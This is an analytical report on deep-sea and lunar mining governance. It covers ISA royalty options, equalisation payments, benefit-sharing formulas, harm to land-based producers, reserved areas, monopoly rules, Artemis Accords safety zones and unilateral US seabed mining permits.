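| Metal | Grade | Assumed price per tonne of metal | Value in a dry tonne of nodules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel | 1.4% | $16,000 | $224 |
| Copper | 1.1% | $11,000 | $121 |
| Cobalt | 0.2% | $50,000 | $100 |
| Manganese, priced as ore | 30% | $500 | $150 |
| **Total** | | | **$595** |

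At about $600 a tonne, a mine with an output of 3 million tonnes a year would produce $1.8 billion worth of metal. A 2% royalty would yield $36 million and a 6% royalty $108 million. If the ISA divided that equally among its 172 member states, each would get about $200,000 or $600,000 a year. Both rates are at the low end of those that Pecoraro and Shah say negotiators have discussed.

The choice of manganese price could change these figures a great deal, because manganese makes up nearly a third of a nodule's dry weight. A briefing note by the International Seabed Authority (2022) distinguishes two main products, a manganese-rich slag and a mix of higher-grade products. The 2025 compilation would use a price for manganese ore but does not specify which one. If the ISA instead used a refined-metal price of $1,700 a tonne, the nodules would be worth $955 a tonne and a 6% royalty would bring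 in $172 million. Keeping an ore price and raising the royalty to nearly 10% would bring in about the same amount.

The other choice is whether to weigh the ore wet or dry. Allseas and The Metals Company plan a capacity of 3 million wet tonnes, and about a quarter of a fresh nodule's weight is water. That leaves 2.25 million dry tonnes, worth $1.35 billion at $600 a tonne. The royalty then falls to $27 million at 2% or $81 million at 6%. The draft would make contractors report both weights.

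The draft also has a bracketed proposal for a further royalty to cover environmental costs, but sets no rate for it either. This royalty would put a price on carbon emissions, genetic material that might lead to medicines, and the value people place on the survival of species nobody has yet described.

### Royalty or profit share

A royalty is a share of what the metal is worth, and a profit share is a share of what remains after costs. The 1994 Agreement allows either a royalty alone or a royalty combined with a profit share, and says the system should not be complicated. The International Seabed Authority (2023) asked negotiators to choose among four options. According to Pecoraro and Shah, most member states favour a royalty alone, although mining companies on land usually pay both.

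Suppose the mine sells $1.8 billion of metal a year and costs $1.5 billion a year to run. A 6% royalty would bring the ISA $108 million, and a 25% share of the $300 million profit would bring it $75 million. If metal prices rise by a quarter, the royalty grows to $135 million and the profit share to about $188 million. If prices fall by a sixth, the profit and the profit share both drop to zero, but the ISA still receives $90 million from the royalty.

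A royalty is also much easier to check. An auditor needs the ore's weight and grade and the listed prices, and the draft would let auditors test the weighing equipment. To check a profit share, the auditor must examine every cost the company claims. This is a good reason for an authority with a small budget to start with a royalty, but under a royalty the public gains little if mining turns out to be very profitable.

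### The equalisation measure

A mine on land usually pays a royalty and corporate income tax. A seabed contractor might pay only the ISA's royalty, because its sponsoring state has exempted it from tax or owns it. The equalisation measure is a second payment intended to keep the contractor's effective tax rate close to that of land-based mining, whatever exemptions sponsors grant (IISD, *ISA Council to Engage in Intersessional Work on Deep-Sea Mining Code*). The June 2026 draft contains only a duty to pay. The formulas are in the 2025 compilation, which offers two versions.

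In the hybrid version, an independent auditor would first establish whether the contractor gets tax exemptions or subsidies from its sponsor. If it does, it would pay an additional royalty after about five years of production:

*Additional royalty = 8% × metal value − compulsory payments to the sponsoring state*

The 8% rate is still in brackets, and the additional royalty cannot fall below zero. For the $1.8 billion mine, an untaxed contractor would owe an additional royalty of $144 million. With a 6% ordinary royalty, the ISA would receive $252 million in total, or about $1.5 million for each member state. If the contractor paid $50 million in tax to its sponsor, the additional royalty would fall to $94 million.

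A contractor without exemptions or subsidies would instead pay enough to bring its taxes up to 25% of its profits. That calculation would include the profits of related companies that handle or process the ore, so a contractor could not avoid the payment by selling its nodules cheaply to a sister company.

The additional royalty gives sponsoring states an incentive to tax contractors up to 8% of the metal value. Until the tax reaches that level, each dollar a sponsor collects reduces the additional royalty the contractor owes the ISA by a dollar, so the contractor pays the same total. A small state would no longer need to offer a tax holiday to attract a miner, which is good. But it would also have an incentive to collect the whole $144 million itself, leaving the ISA with only the ordinary royalty. The compilation does not discuss this effect, which follows from the arithmetic.

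The alternative version is a 25% share of each contract's accumulated profits, minus payments to the sponsor. Losses would carry forward and grow by 10% a year. If a mine paid its sponsor no tax, started with a $1 billion loss and then made $300 million a year, it would pay nothing for four years and about $55 million in the fifth.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported in July that the Council no longer listed the equalisation measure as an outstanding issue. Brazil thought the measure might need further input.

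### Changing the rates later

The Council would review the payment system and the rates five years after the first mine began commercial production. A proposed standard would have the Legal and Technical Commission compare effective tax rates on land and at sea:

*Effective tax rate = payments to the ISA and governments ÷ net cash flow before tax*

The Commission would compare what seabed miners pay with what they would owe under the tax rules of countries that together produce at least 80% of the same metals on land. If seabed miners paid noticeably more or less, it would recommend new rates. The proposal presumes that rates should stay the same, so anyone seeking a change would need evidence that the existing rates were wrong.

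New rates would apply to existing mines, although one bracketed phrase would exempt each contract for its first five years. Changing the system would be harder, because a disputed paragraph would require the contractor's agreement before the ISA could replace a royalty with a royalty plus a profit share. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that several delegates stressed on 16 July 2026 that contractors need predictability. This is reasonable, since a company will not spend billions on a mine whose terms can change at any time. But a miner that starts under a royalty-only system could keep it for decades, however profitable its machines became.

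The review would also depend on industry figures, because the ISA's financial model would take its cash flows from contractors' own feasibility studies and annual reports. A company that overstated its costs would appear more heavily taxed than it was, which would strengthen the case for lower rates, so independent cost estimates would be worth paying for.

### Dividing the money

Before paying any state, the ISA would use its income to cover its own administration, then the Enterprise (its planned mining company), and then assistance to land-based producers. The proposed budget for 2027 and 2028 is about $15 million a year. One mine paying a 2% royalty would bring in $36 million, so administration could use more than 40% of it unless contractors' fees covered the cost.

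The ISA's Finance Committee has studied formulas for sharing the rest. The International Seabed Authority (2023) describes a consultant's report that compared three of them, using standard measures of inequality and global social welfare. Such formulas generally start from population and give extra weight to poorer countries. A simple version looks like this:

*Share of country i = nᵢ × (1 / yᵢ)ᵉ ÷ the same quantity summed over all countries*

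Here *n* is population, *y* is income per person, and *e* sets how strongly the formula favours poorer countries. If two countries have equal populations but one has ten times the income per person of the other, they split the money equally at *e* = 0. The poorer country gets 76% at *e* = 0.5 and 91% at *e* = 1. This example illustrates the method, and the ISA's formulas differ in detail.

Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet (2026), in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, used the formula proposed to the Finance Committee in 2025 to calculate yearly payments, in 2018 dollars, for a scenario with six mines. Greenpeace, which wants a moratorium, commissioned the work.

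| | 2028–2030 | 2031–2035 | 2036–2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average African state | $344,000 | $1.8 million | $3.4 million |
| Average Pacific island state | $46,000 | $241,000 | $468,000 |
| Brazil | $2.3 million | $12.2 million | $23.6 million |

In the early years, the payments would be about 0.001% of a country's GDP. Pecoraro and Shah cite an earlier study projecting that more than half of states would receive less than $50,000 a year in the medium term.

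Under a formula designed to favour the poor, the average African state would get 0.49% of the ISA's royalties. The implied total for all states is about $70 million a year at first and $700 million later. An equal split among 172 states would give each 0.58%, which is slightly more for the average African state and about nine times as much for the average Pacific island state. But it would also pay Nauru, with about 12,000 people, the same as India. If the beneficiary is humankind, a formula based on population is easier to defend, even though the islands closest to the mining would get almost nothing from it.

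These figures come from a cash-flow model that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built for the ISA. The scenario begins in 2028, which is now implausible because the regulations are unfinished. The payments also appear to be shares of total royalties before the ISA deducts its own costs, so actual payments would be lower.

Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet also calculate that contractors would keep 98% of revenue at first and 94% later. These figures are correct but easy to misread because, as the two acknowledge, they are shares of revenue before subtracting the cost of building and running the mines. Their stronger point is that no formula for dividing a small sum can make it larger. The consultant who compared the formulas took the amount of money as given and considered only how to divide it.

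### Payments or a common heritage fund

If individual payments are small, the ISA could pool the money instead. Its Finance Committee has been developing a common heritage fund, which would pay for research, training and capacity-building. The ISA also has a plan for the fund by a consultant, Cooper, titled *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*. The ISA's Technical Study 31, on equitable sharing, covers direct distribution and a global fund, which might pay for public goods such as disease control or action on climate change.

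A payment of $46,000 would barely cover sending a delegation to Kingston, but a fund that pooled all 172 small shares could pay for a research programme. A fund would also help with the question of who counts as humankind. Pecoraro and Shah note that the ISA has in effect treated "mankind" as its own member states, leaving out about thirty others. Paying those states would reward them for staying out of the ISA, while excluding them gives them a reason to mine on their own. Spending the fund on public goods largely avoids this choice, because a vaccine or an open database is useful in every country.

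Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet object that governments would be accepting a fund because there was too little money to distribute, without having decided that programmes were fairer than payments. They also criticise the lack of a guaranteed minimum for developing countries. But the ISA could not promise one without a reserve or higher royalties, because its income would depend on metal prices and a handful of mines.

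Governments are not ready to choose how to share the benefits. In July 2026 Costa Rica complained that the Council had not given benefit-sharing its own agenda item and that discussion of alternatives to the fund had been cut short. Brazil, Argentina, Mexico, Indonesia, Switzerland and the Bahamas joined it in asking for a study of all the options before mining begins. Jamaica supported developing the fund as long as it did not rule out other mechanisms. A bracketed paragraph in the draft regulations would require the Assembly to adopt sharing rules before commercial production starts. That deadline would be worth keeping, because once royalties arrive, whoever manages them will have an interest in preserving the existing arrangement.

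### Countries that mine the same metals on land

Seabed mining would add to the supply of four metals and could lower their prices. The 1982 text of UNCLOS limited seabed production to protect land-based producers. The 1994 Agreement replaced the limits with an economic assistance fund for developing countries whose economies seabed mining seriously harms. The fund's only sources are voluntary contributions and whatever contractors' payments remain after the ISA covers its administrative costs.

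An ISA study covered 13 developing producers: Chile, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Gabon, Laos, Madagascar, Mauritania, Mongolia, Namibia, Papua New Guinea, Peru, Zambia and Zimbabwe. At the grades used above, six mines of 3 million dry tonnes each would add roughly 27% to the world's mined manganese, 12% to its cobalt, 7% to its nickel and less than 1% to its copper, relative to 2024 output. Gabon, which exports manganese, and the Congo, which dominates cobalt, would therefore be much more exposed to competition from seabed mining than Chile or Peru, which mostly mine copper.

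In July 2026 Oceans North, a Canadian conservation group, told the Council about an economic report that modelled these losses. In a peak year of seabed production, land-based mining could lose $1.9 billion, far more than the ISA might earn that year. The Pew Charitable Trusts added that, according to the same study, the ISA's income would be less than the losses to developing countries.

At $108 million a mine, the ISA would need about 18 mines to cover the $1.9 billion loss, and that many mines would push prices down further and reduce royalties. In the six-mine scenario, even the later royalties of about $700 million would cover little more than a third of the loss. These comparisons are rough, because the two studies may not assume the same number of mines or the same prices. Part of the producers' loss is a gain to buyers, who pay less for batteries and steel. But the buyers are mostly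 in industrialised countries and China, and UNCLOS has no provision for them to compensate Gabon.

The Economic Planning Commission, which does not exist yet, is meant to study the effects on land-based producers, work out who has been harmed and help manage the assistance. In July the Council again failed to agree on how to elect the commission's members, and the African Group expressed "profound regret". Talks are to resume in 2027.

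The delay could also create a legal gap. Under the 1994 Agreement, the Legal and Technical Commission does the planning commission's work until the Council decides otherwise or the ISA approves the first mining plan. If the ISA approved a plan before electing the planning commission, no body would clearly be responsible for that work just as the harm became possible. This is the best argument for the position of Spain and Russia, which want the planning commission in place before the Council considers the first application.

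### What changes when the mine has no miners

A mine on land usually benefits its host country beyond the royalties it pays. Workers pay income tax and spend their wages nearby, and the company buys fuel, food and repairs. No community surrounds a seabed mine, so its sponsoring country receives these benefits only if the ship's crew or suppliers are its nationals. The 2022 trial had a team of 130 on board. Judging by their design, untethered vehicles and an automated surface platform would need fewer people, many of whom could work in another country. Royalties and taxes would then be almost the only benefits left, which strengthens the case for setting the rates carefully.

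Automation also affects the choice between a royalty and a profit share. If software cut the example mine's costs by $100 million a year, the royalty would not change, but a 25% profit share would bring in $25 million more a year. If the ISA expects automation to make mining much cheaper, it therefore has a reason to want some share of the profit.

Software makes profits easier to move. A contractor in Nauru or Bahrain could pay $100 million a year to a parent company abroad for the program that steers its vehicles. Its profit would fall by that amount and the ISA's share of the profit would fall by $25 million, while the royalty stayed the same. The draft regulations would let the Council replace such a fee with the price that independent companies would have agreed on. That works for a shipload of fuel but poorly for a program that nobody else sells.

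The hybrid equalisation measure handles this better. Its top-up counts the income of related companies whose business depends substantially on the minerals, so it would add the parent's software fee back into the total. It would not count an independent supplier's income, and it would not apply to a contractor whose tax exemption put it under the additional royalty instead. The safest design would be a royalty that accounting cannot reduce, plus a profit share calculated for the whole corporate group.

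A collector that photographs the seabed all day also builds up an image library that could train the next generation of robots. The second equalisation option would count income from selling data as revenue, whereas the royalty covers only metal. But none of the formulas would capture the gain to a company that used the images to improve its own software, because it would sell no data. Requiring the contractor to hand over a copy of the data would be simpler than trying to tax it.

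### Training, technology and data

Exploration contracts already require contractors to train people from developing countries, and delegates praised the programme in July. But the African Group asked for an assessment of its long-term results, including who gets the places and whether institutions in trainees' home countries gain lasting skills. Tonga pointed to difficulties in selecting candidates. These are sensible questions, because the number of people trained does not measure the programme's long-term results.

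Autonomy makes the content of the training more important. A trainee who learns to steer a collector from a control van may be learning a job that software will soon do. Skills in analysing vehicle logs, checking image classifiers or assessing environmental data would stay useful for longer, and developing countries could use them to supervise the companies they sponsor. Training in these skills would help small states, which struggle to exercise effective control because they lack technical capacity.

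The original Part XI obliged miners to make their technology available to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms, but the 1994 Agreement dropped that obligation. Developing states and the Enterprise must now seek technology on the open market or through joint ventures, and if they cannot get it, the ISA may ask contractors to cooperate. The valuable part of an autonomous fleet is the software and the data used to develop it. A buyer who gets the vehicle without the right to modify its program still depends on the seller, so a useful transfer would include the source code, or at least the tools to retrain the classifier.

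Sharing data looks the most promising of the three. It costs a contractor little, since the machines record the data anyway, and any number of countries can use the same file. The ISA already runs a database, DeepData, and in July the Council asked its Secretariat to make data management a priority. The draft regulations would make information public by default, but a contractor could keep it confidential if the Legal and Technical Commission accepted that releasing it carried a substantial risk of serious or unfair economic harm. Companies will probably make that argument for their labelled images. The ISA could respond by delaying publication of the images for a few years, until the commercial advantage had faded.

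Benefits such as training do not replace money for a country that loses export income, because a place on a marine biology course does not help a manganese miner in Gabon who has lost their job. They make more sense as a substitute for the $46,000 payments. Decision-makers should be open about whether these benefits are replacing those payments or compensation for lost exports.

Voluntary promises are an even weaker substitute. Impossible Metals (2025) promised American Samoa a share of its profits if the company won a lease in nearby US waters, which lie outside the Area. But the company also argued that such communities' returns should not depend on the leaseholder's discretion, and it asked Congress to give them a share of federal royalties. By the same reasoning, humankind's returns from mining should not depend on the miner's discretion.

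### Benefits from space

Space law contains a similar ideal but no payment system to carry it out. Article I of the Outer Space Treaty requires that the exploration and use of space benefit all countries, and calls them "the province of all mankind". This phrase describes an activity open to everyone but does not assign ownership of the minerals, as UNCLOS does for the seabed. It is hard to derive a duty to pay from Article I, though mining in complete secrecy and sharing nothing would be difficult to reconcile with it.

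In 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on how to apply this principle. It encourages cooperation with developing countries but leaves states free to decide all aspects of their participation, on terms acceptable to both sides. Only the Moon Agreement goes further by promising a regime for sharing benefits, though it does not guarantee equal shares.

The major space powers have stayed out of the Moon Agreement for different reasons. American opponents argued that investors would not take the risks of lunar mining if countries that had taken none could claim part of the return. The L5 Society, which promoted settlements in space, campaigned against the agreement in Washington. The Soviet Union resisted the common heritage wording during the negotiations. Russia has objected to national mining laws but has not joined the agreement, the only treaty that would replace them with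 a system for sharing benefits.

The American position has a reasonable economic basis. Nobody yet earns anything from lunar mining, and a levy on an industry with no income could stop it from starting. But adjusting the levy's timing and rate can address this problem, and the ISA's formulas show that a levy can start low, begin after five years, or apply only to profits. The lack of income now does not justify letting a successful mine pay nothing later, particularly if the first arrivals use up the few craters with good ice.

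Royalties are harder to set on the Moon than on the seabed. Delivery to the Moon on early commercial landers has cost on the order of $1 million a kilogram. A tonne of water produced there would therefore save about $1 billion in freight, and a 2% royalty on that notional value would be $20 million, even though nobody had sold the water. Helium-3 sold on Earth would be much easier to charge for because it has a buyer and a price. At about $20 million a kilogram, a 2% royalty would yield $400,000 a kilogram.

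The Hague group's proposals and the Artemis Accords avoid these difficulties because neither requires payments. Governments already share some benefits in kind. NASA lends Apollo samples to researchers around the world, and in 2025 China agreed to lend lunar soil from Chang'e 5 to institutions in six countries, including the United States. In both cases the owner decides what to lend and to whom, and has no obligation to lend anything.

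States could make some of this dependable by requiring their licensed miners to publish maps of the ice they find after a fixed period, and to leave part of each deposit untouched for science. Autonomous rovers would collect the mapping data as they work. The rule would cost little and would not require setting a price for water. The maps would also help later arrivals, including poorer countries that join another state's mission, find the remaining ice.

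## Preventing a few operators from controlling the best sites

Maps of lunar ice will help latecomers only if the first arrivals leave them sites to mine. Seabed miners could also crowd one another out. UNCLOS tries to prevent this with reserved sites, a publicly owned mining company and a ban on monopolies. Space law has none of these, and its nearest equivalent, the safety zone, could also help the first arrival keep others out.

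### Reserved areas

A nodule applicant must offer the ISA two areas of seabed of equal estimated commercial value and hand over its survey data on both. The ISA then chooses which area to reserve. The applicant has no reason to make one area worse, because it may be left with that one.

The method works only if the ISA knows as much about the area as the applicant does. A company whose robots had photographed every nodule could send the ISA a coarse map and use a detailed one to decide where to divide the area. The ISA could guard against this by asking for the raw images.

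Seven of the 19 nodule exploration contracts cover reserved areas, according to the International Seabed Authority. Their sponsors are China, the Cook Islands, Jamaica, Kiribati, Nauru, Singapore and Tonga. UNCLOS does not define a developing state, and China and Singapore have both qualified as one, although China has the world's second-largest economy and Singapore is one of the richest countries per person.

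Foreign companies can still own the contractors. The Metals Company owns the contractors sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, Mongabay reported. Until early 2025, another firm in its group, DeepGreen Engineering, had a services agreement with Kiribati's contractor, Marawa. The group was therefore involved in three of the seven reserved sites, each under a different sponsor.

When that agreement ended, Marawa asked the ISA to suspend its obligations until it found a new partner. It was still negotiating with candidates in December 2025. Kiribati's experience supports allowing foreign partners, since a small state without one may hold a site it cannot explore. But if the partner supplies the ship, the money and the engineers, the reserved area may mainly give a foreign company access to a site for which its own government could not have sponsored it. How often that happens will depend on the test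 of effective control, which the Council has not settled.

### A mining company without a mine

The Enterprise gets the first chance to use a reserved area. Under the 1982 text of UNCLOS, governments would have had to help finance its first mine. The 1994 Agreement cancelled that duty and required the Enterprise to start with joint ventures, which must follow "sound commercial principles". The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 20 July 2026* (2026) reports that Russia and India pointed out in July that nobody has defined these principles. France thought some steps towards setting up the Enterprise were premature, and Poland questioned a larger budget for it.

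The Enterprise also lacks leverage over potential partners. A bracketed paragraph in the draft regulations would require the International Seabed Authority (ISA) to adopt rules for joint ventures before it approves any mining contract. Opponents do not want other miners to wait for those rules, so a compromise in the ISA's text would apply the condition only to contractors already in a joint venture with the Enterprise. That would make the requirement much weaker, because the companies the Enterprise needs to attract could mine without partnering with it.

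If the Enterprise does not apply for a reserved area within 15 years, the contractor that gave up the area may apply, provided it offers the Enterprise a partnership. The 15 years run from the date of reservation or from the day the Enterprise begins to operate independently, whichever is later. The Enterprise is not yet independent, so the period has not started, and the delay protects the reserved areas from such applications. However, applicants under US law have already made claims that overlap about 80,000 square kilometres of reserved seabed, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

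### Who holds the contracts

The table counts the exploration contracts in force at the end of January 2026 by the state that holds or sponsors them.

| State | Nodules | Sulphides | Crusts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| India | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Russia | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| France | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Germany | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Japan | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
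| United Kingdom | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Eight states with one each | 7 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Interoceanmetal, a six-state consortium | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **19** | **8** | **4** | **31** |

Four states account for 14 of the 31 contracts, and Russia also belongs to the consortium. The distribution is uneven but not close to a monopoly.

A contractor's ownership can change before its sponsoring state confirms that it will continue its sponsorship. Both British contracts belong to UK Seabed Resources, whose parent, Loke Marine Minerals, went bankrupt. In October 2025 the contractor reported that another company, Glomar Minerals, had taken over Loke's rights, and the British government confirmed its sponsorship six weeks later. A buyer could collect several contracts by acquiring failed parent companies.

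### What counts as a monopoly

UNCLOS makes the prevention of monopolies one of the aims of seabed mining but does not define a monopoly. Annex III comes closest, with two limits that the International Seabed Authority's *Briefing note on Monopolization* (2026) sets out. The ISA need not approve a state's new nodule site if, together with its existing ones, it would cover more than:

- 30% of a circle of 400,000 square kilometres around the new site, which is 120,000 square kilometres;
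- 2% of all the seabed that the ISA has not reserved or closed to mining.

The 2% limit has almost no practical effect. The Area covers about 170 million square kilometres, so 2% is about 3.4 million, while all 31 exploration contracts together cover only 1.5 million. The 30% limit could restrict a state with two full-sized sites side by side, but neither limit applies to sulphides, crusts or reserved areas. Only two of China's five contracts would therefore count, and they lie in different parts of the Pacific. The ISA may also waive both limits if it finds that no monopoly would result.

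The draft regulations have included another definition of monopolising since 2023, without any substantive discussion of it. Monopolising would mean being able to control more than 75% of a year's output of similar ore, once at least two mines are in commercial production. A company that owned three of four mines with equal output would control exactly 75% and so would not count as a monopolist.

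In the International Seabed Authority's *Briefing note and revised proposal on Monopolization* (2026), Trinidad and Tobago, which leads the talks on this subject, proposed leaving the criteria to a technical standard. Under a new clause in the regulations, the Legal and Technical Commission would consider each plan alongside the applicant's other contracts "or associated arrangements" and ask whether together they would produce "a concentration of control by any State or entity" that is inconsistent with Part XI.

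The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that delegates liked the general idea on 16 July, but some asked what "associated arrangements" and "concentration of control" meant. "Associated arrangements" might mean only joint ventures and options to buy, or it might also include service agreements, software licences and contracts to purchase the ore. "Concentration of control" needs a threshold or a list of factors. Part XI provides neither, so without a standard the Commission would be checking applications against an undefined term. Some delegations therefore want the standard in place before the first mining application.

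An alternative version of the rule on rejecting applications has slightly more support but a worse flaw. One participant warned that it could let the Commission recommend a plan even if the ISA had made no finding on monopoly.

The draft rules on selling a contract are stricter in one respect, because a bracketed clause would block a sale that gave the buyer or its corporate group dominance in any one metal worldwide. Trinidad and Tobago's text deletes a similar phrase from the rule on new applications. If the Council adopted both texts, a company that could not buy a contract because of this clause could still gain the same dominance by applying for a new site.

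### Concentration beyond the sites

Suppose ten companies from ten countries each run one mine of equal size, so that each has 10% of the industry by contracts or area. If seven of them use the same navigation software, its supplier can change or switch off 70% of the industry's vehicles, and one faulty update could send all seven fleets into protected zones on the same day. The example is hypothetical, but the conditions for it exist. Impossible Metals, for example, has plans for both the German contract area and the Bahraini blocks.

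Few contractors have a working vehicle. China Minmetals postponed a trial planned for October 2025 after extreme seas damaged its collector, and Beijing Pioneer Hi-Tech put off a joint test until 2026. Contractors without a working vehicle may end up hiring one from the same two or three suppliers. Processing could be just as concentrated. China already refines most of the world's cobalt, and the ISA's mandate does not extend to processing on land.

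Regulators should require each contractor to show that it can operate, stop and recover its vehicles if its software supplier withdraws. They should not refuse a licence because a supplier is popular, since contractors may have chosen it because its software is the safest. Applicants could also name their vehicle maker, software supplier and main ore buyer, so that the ISA could publish market shares for each. A broad reading of "associated arrangements" would give the Commission a basis for requesting this information.

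### The best places on the Moon

The Moon's axis barely tilts, so the polar craters that hold ice stay dark while a few nearby ridges are in sunlight for most of the year. Solar panels on those ridges could power machines in the craters. The best of these ridges are only a few hundred metres across.

A company could dominate a ridge without claiming it. When the Sun is 1.5 degrees above the horizon, a solar mast 10 metres tall casts a shadow about 380 metres long. A second operator might be free to land in that shadow but have no sunlight for its panels.

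### Safety zones

Under the Artemis Accords, a safety zone is the area in which an operation, or an accident during it, could reasonably cause harmful interference. The country responsible tells the other signatories and the UN Secretary-General where the zone is, and signatories coordinate with one another before working inside it. The zone's size should reflect the operation and follow accepted engineering principles, and the zone ends when the operation does. The signatories also promise to respect free access to all parts of the Moon.

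Supporters argue that this only puts into practice the Outer Space Treaty's duty to consult before causing harmful interference. Spacecraft landing nearby can damage equipment. When Apollo 12 landed about 160 metres from Surveyor 3, an earlier American probe, its exhaust sandblasted the probe with dust, which the Moon has no air to slow.

Critics argue that a safety zone everyone must heed works much like a fence, which would breach the ban on appropriation in Article II of the Outer Space Treaty. The operator proposes the size of its own zone, and the Artemis Accords set no maximum, whereas the law of the sea generally limits safety zones around offshore installations to 500 metres. A robotic mine could also run for decades, so a "temporary" zone might last that long.

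A safety zone that lets the first operator refuse entry to newcomers gives it exclusive control of the ground, which is hard to reconcile with Article II of the Outer Space Treaty. If the operator must instead share its schedule and adjust its work when a newcomer asks to enter, the zone only coordinates their activities.

### One excavator in an icy crater

Suppose ice lies under a circular crater floor 2 kilometres across, and a robotic excavator digs a pit 100 metres square at the edge of the floor. The pit covers about 0.3% of the ice, but the share inside the excavator's safety zone depends on the radius its owner chooses.

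| Radius | Justification | Share of the ice inside the zone |
|---|---|---|
| 200 metres | Tests show that onboard software reliably stops the machine at a boundary | 2% |
| 1 kilometre | The owner allows a wide margin for dust and navigation errors | 39% |
| 2.9 kilometres | The machine could drive this far during eight hours without contact | 100% |

With zones of 1 kilometre, a second operator on the opposite edge would bring the total to 78%. A third could not set up anywhere on the ice without overlapping an existing zone, so two small pits would force every later operator to negotiate.

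The table also shows that a company can justify a larger zone if its software is less reliable. The Accords do not address this perverse incentive. States could remove it by limiting each zone to the stopping distance the machine has achieved in tests, plus a fixed allowance for dust. A lander needs a much wider zone, but only during landing and take-off.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | On the seabed | How an operator could get around it |
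|---|---|---|
| Cap on area | Draft limit of 75,000 km² of nodules per contractor | Apply through a second subsidiary |
| Time limit | Draft term of 20 or 30 years, with extensions | Keep extending |
| Relinquishment | Explorers of sulphides must give up 75% of their area by year 10, and explorers of crusts two-thirds | Ask for a deferral, or give back the worst ground |
| Use it or lose it | The Council could close a mine after five years' suspension | Keep a token fleet working |
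| International registration | The ISA keeps a register and can refuse a site | Work outside the ISA |

The area cap is less restrictive than it appears. At the rate Allseas and The Metals Company plan, a mine would clear about 237 square kilometres a year. Even if only a fifth of a 75,000-square-kilometre site were worth mining, it would last more than 60 years. The cap should be much lower for mining contracts and should apply to the whole corporate group.

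Time limits have hardly constrained explorers. Six nodule exploration contracts date from 2001 and were due to end in 2016. In March 2026 the Council approved their third five-year extension, which takes them to 2031, 30 years after they began, and none has yet led to a mine. The contractors could fairly blame the lack of mining regulations, but the ISA should not let mining contracts run on in the same way. One option in the draft regulations would start the contract term only when commercial production begins, so the term would never expire for a company that never started mining. The only pressure on that company would be its duty to make "reasonable efforts" to start. The Council should choose the option that starts the term on the day of signing.

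Relinquishment, which requires operators to give back part of their area, is the only remedy that has led them to do so. The International Seabed Authority (ISA) reported in May that Germany had given up 75% of its sulphide area. But five of the six contracts on the ISA's sulphide schedule have had at least one deadline postponed.

Use-it-or-lose-it rules reward companies for mining before anyone understands the environmental damage. They also become easier to evade as machines get cheaper, since a single robot might keep a site nominally active. The ISA would need to set a minimum output and exempt pauses that a regulator has ordered.

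No authority can limit how much ground an operator holds on the Moon or take any of it back. Luxembourg's 36-month rule on unused authorisations does not bind operators licensed elsewhere. The Hague group's proposed register would come closest to a common system, but it would mostly record who arrived first unless it came with the group's limits on the area and length of priority rights.

The signatories to the Accords could begin without a new treaty by agreeing on a maximum zone size, an expiry date for idle sites and a limit on the share of any one deposit that a single operator's zones may cover. However, China and Russia have not signed, and a rover from either country could enter a signatory's zone with no duty to recognise it.

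## Mining outside the shared regime

A company can bypass the ISA by getting a permit from a government that never joined UNCLOS. The United States never joined, and it is now processing applications to mine the Area under American law. The Metals Company is furthest ahead. Its subsidiaries NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML) hold ISA exploration contracts, and a third, TMC USA, has applied for an American permit. If it gets one, the first commercial seabed mine could open with no sponsoring state and no royalty to the ISA.

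### The American permit

The Metals Company announced its plan in March 2025, just before the last day of an ISA Council meeting. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Secretary-General Leticia Carvalho warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law. Four weeks later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14285, which directed federal agencies to speed up seabed mining in and beyond American waters and called for a report on whether countries could share the benefits.

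The legal basis is the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to explore and mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), Congress meant the act as an interim measure until a treaty replaced it.

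According to the law firm Perkins Coie, an exploration licence covers surveys, environmental studies and possibly limited sampling. Mining at scale needs a separate commercial recovery permit. Since 21 January 2026, a NOAA rule has let companies apply for both at once, and TMC USA filed the first combined application the next day. Greenpeace (2026) noted in a briefing to the ISA that the new filing raised the area the company expects to mine to 65,000 square kilometres. Three days before the filing, NORI had asked the ISA to extend its exploration contract until 2031.

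Other companies have followed. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Permit Applications and Consultation Requests Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* (2026) lists exploration applications from American Metal Resources, SeaX and American Deep Sea Minerals. A Vancouver company, Deep Sea Minerals, applied through an American subsidiary for a site that could reach 150,000 square kilometres, according to Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026). That is twice the maximum area the ISA's draft would allow one nodule contractor.

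The combined application has to pass through five stages:

1. NOAA checks that the application is complete. It confirmed this on 28 April 2026, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA Consolidated Application for Nodule Recovery* (2026).
2. The public comments. NOAA (2026) scheduled a virtual hearing for 13 October, and comments closed six days later.
3. NOAA decides whether to certify the application. It must first assess the company's finances, its technology and its mining plan, as the trade magazine WorkBoat reported.
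4. NOAA proposes terms and publishes a draft environmental impact statement, normally within 180 days of certification, according to the Environmental Law Institute.
5. NOAA completes the impact statement, then issues or refuses the licence and permit.

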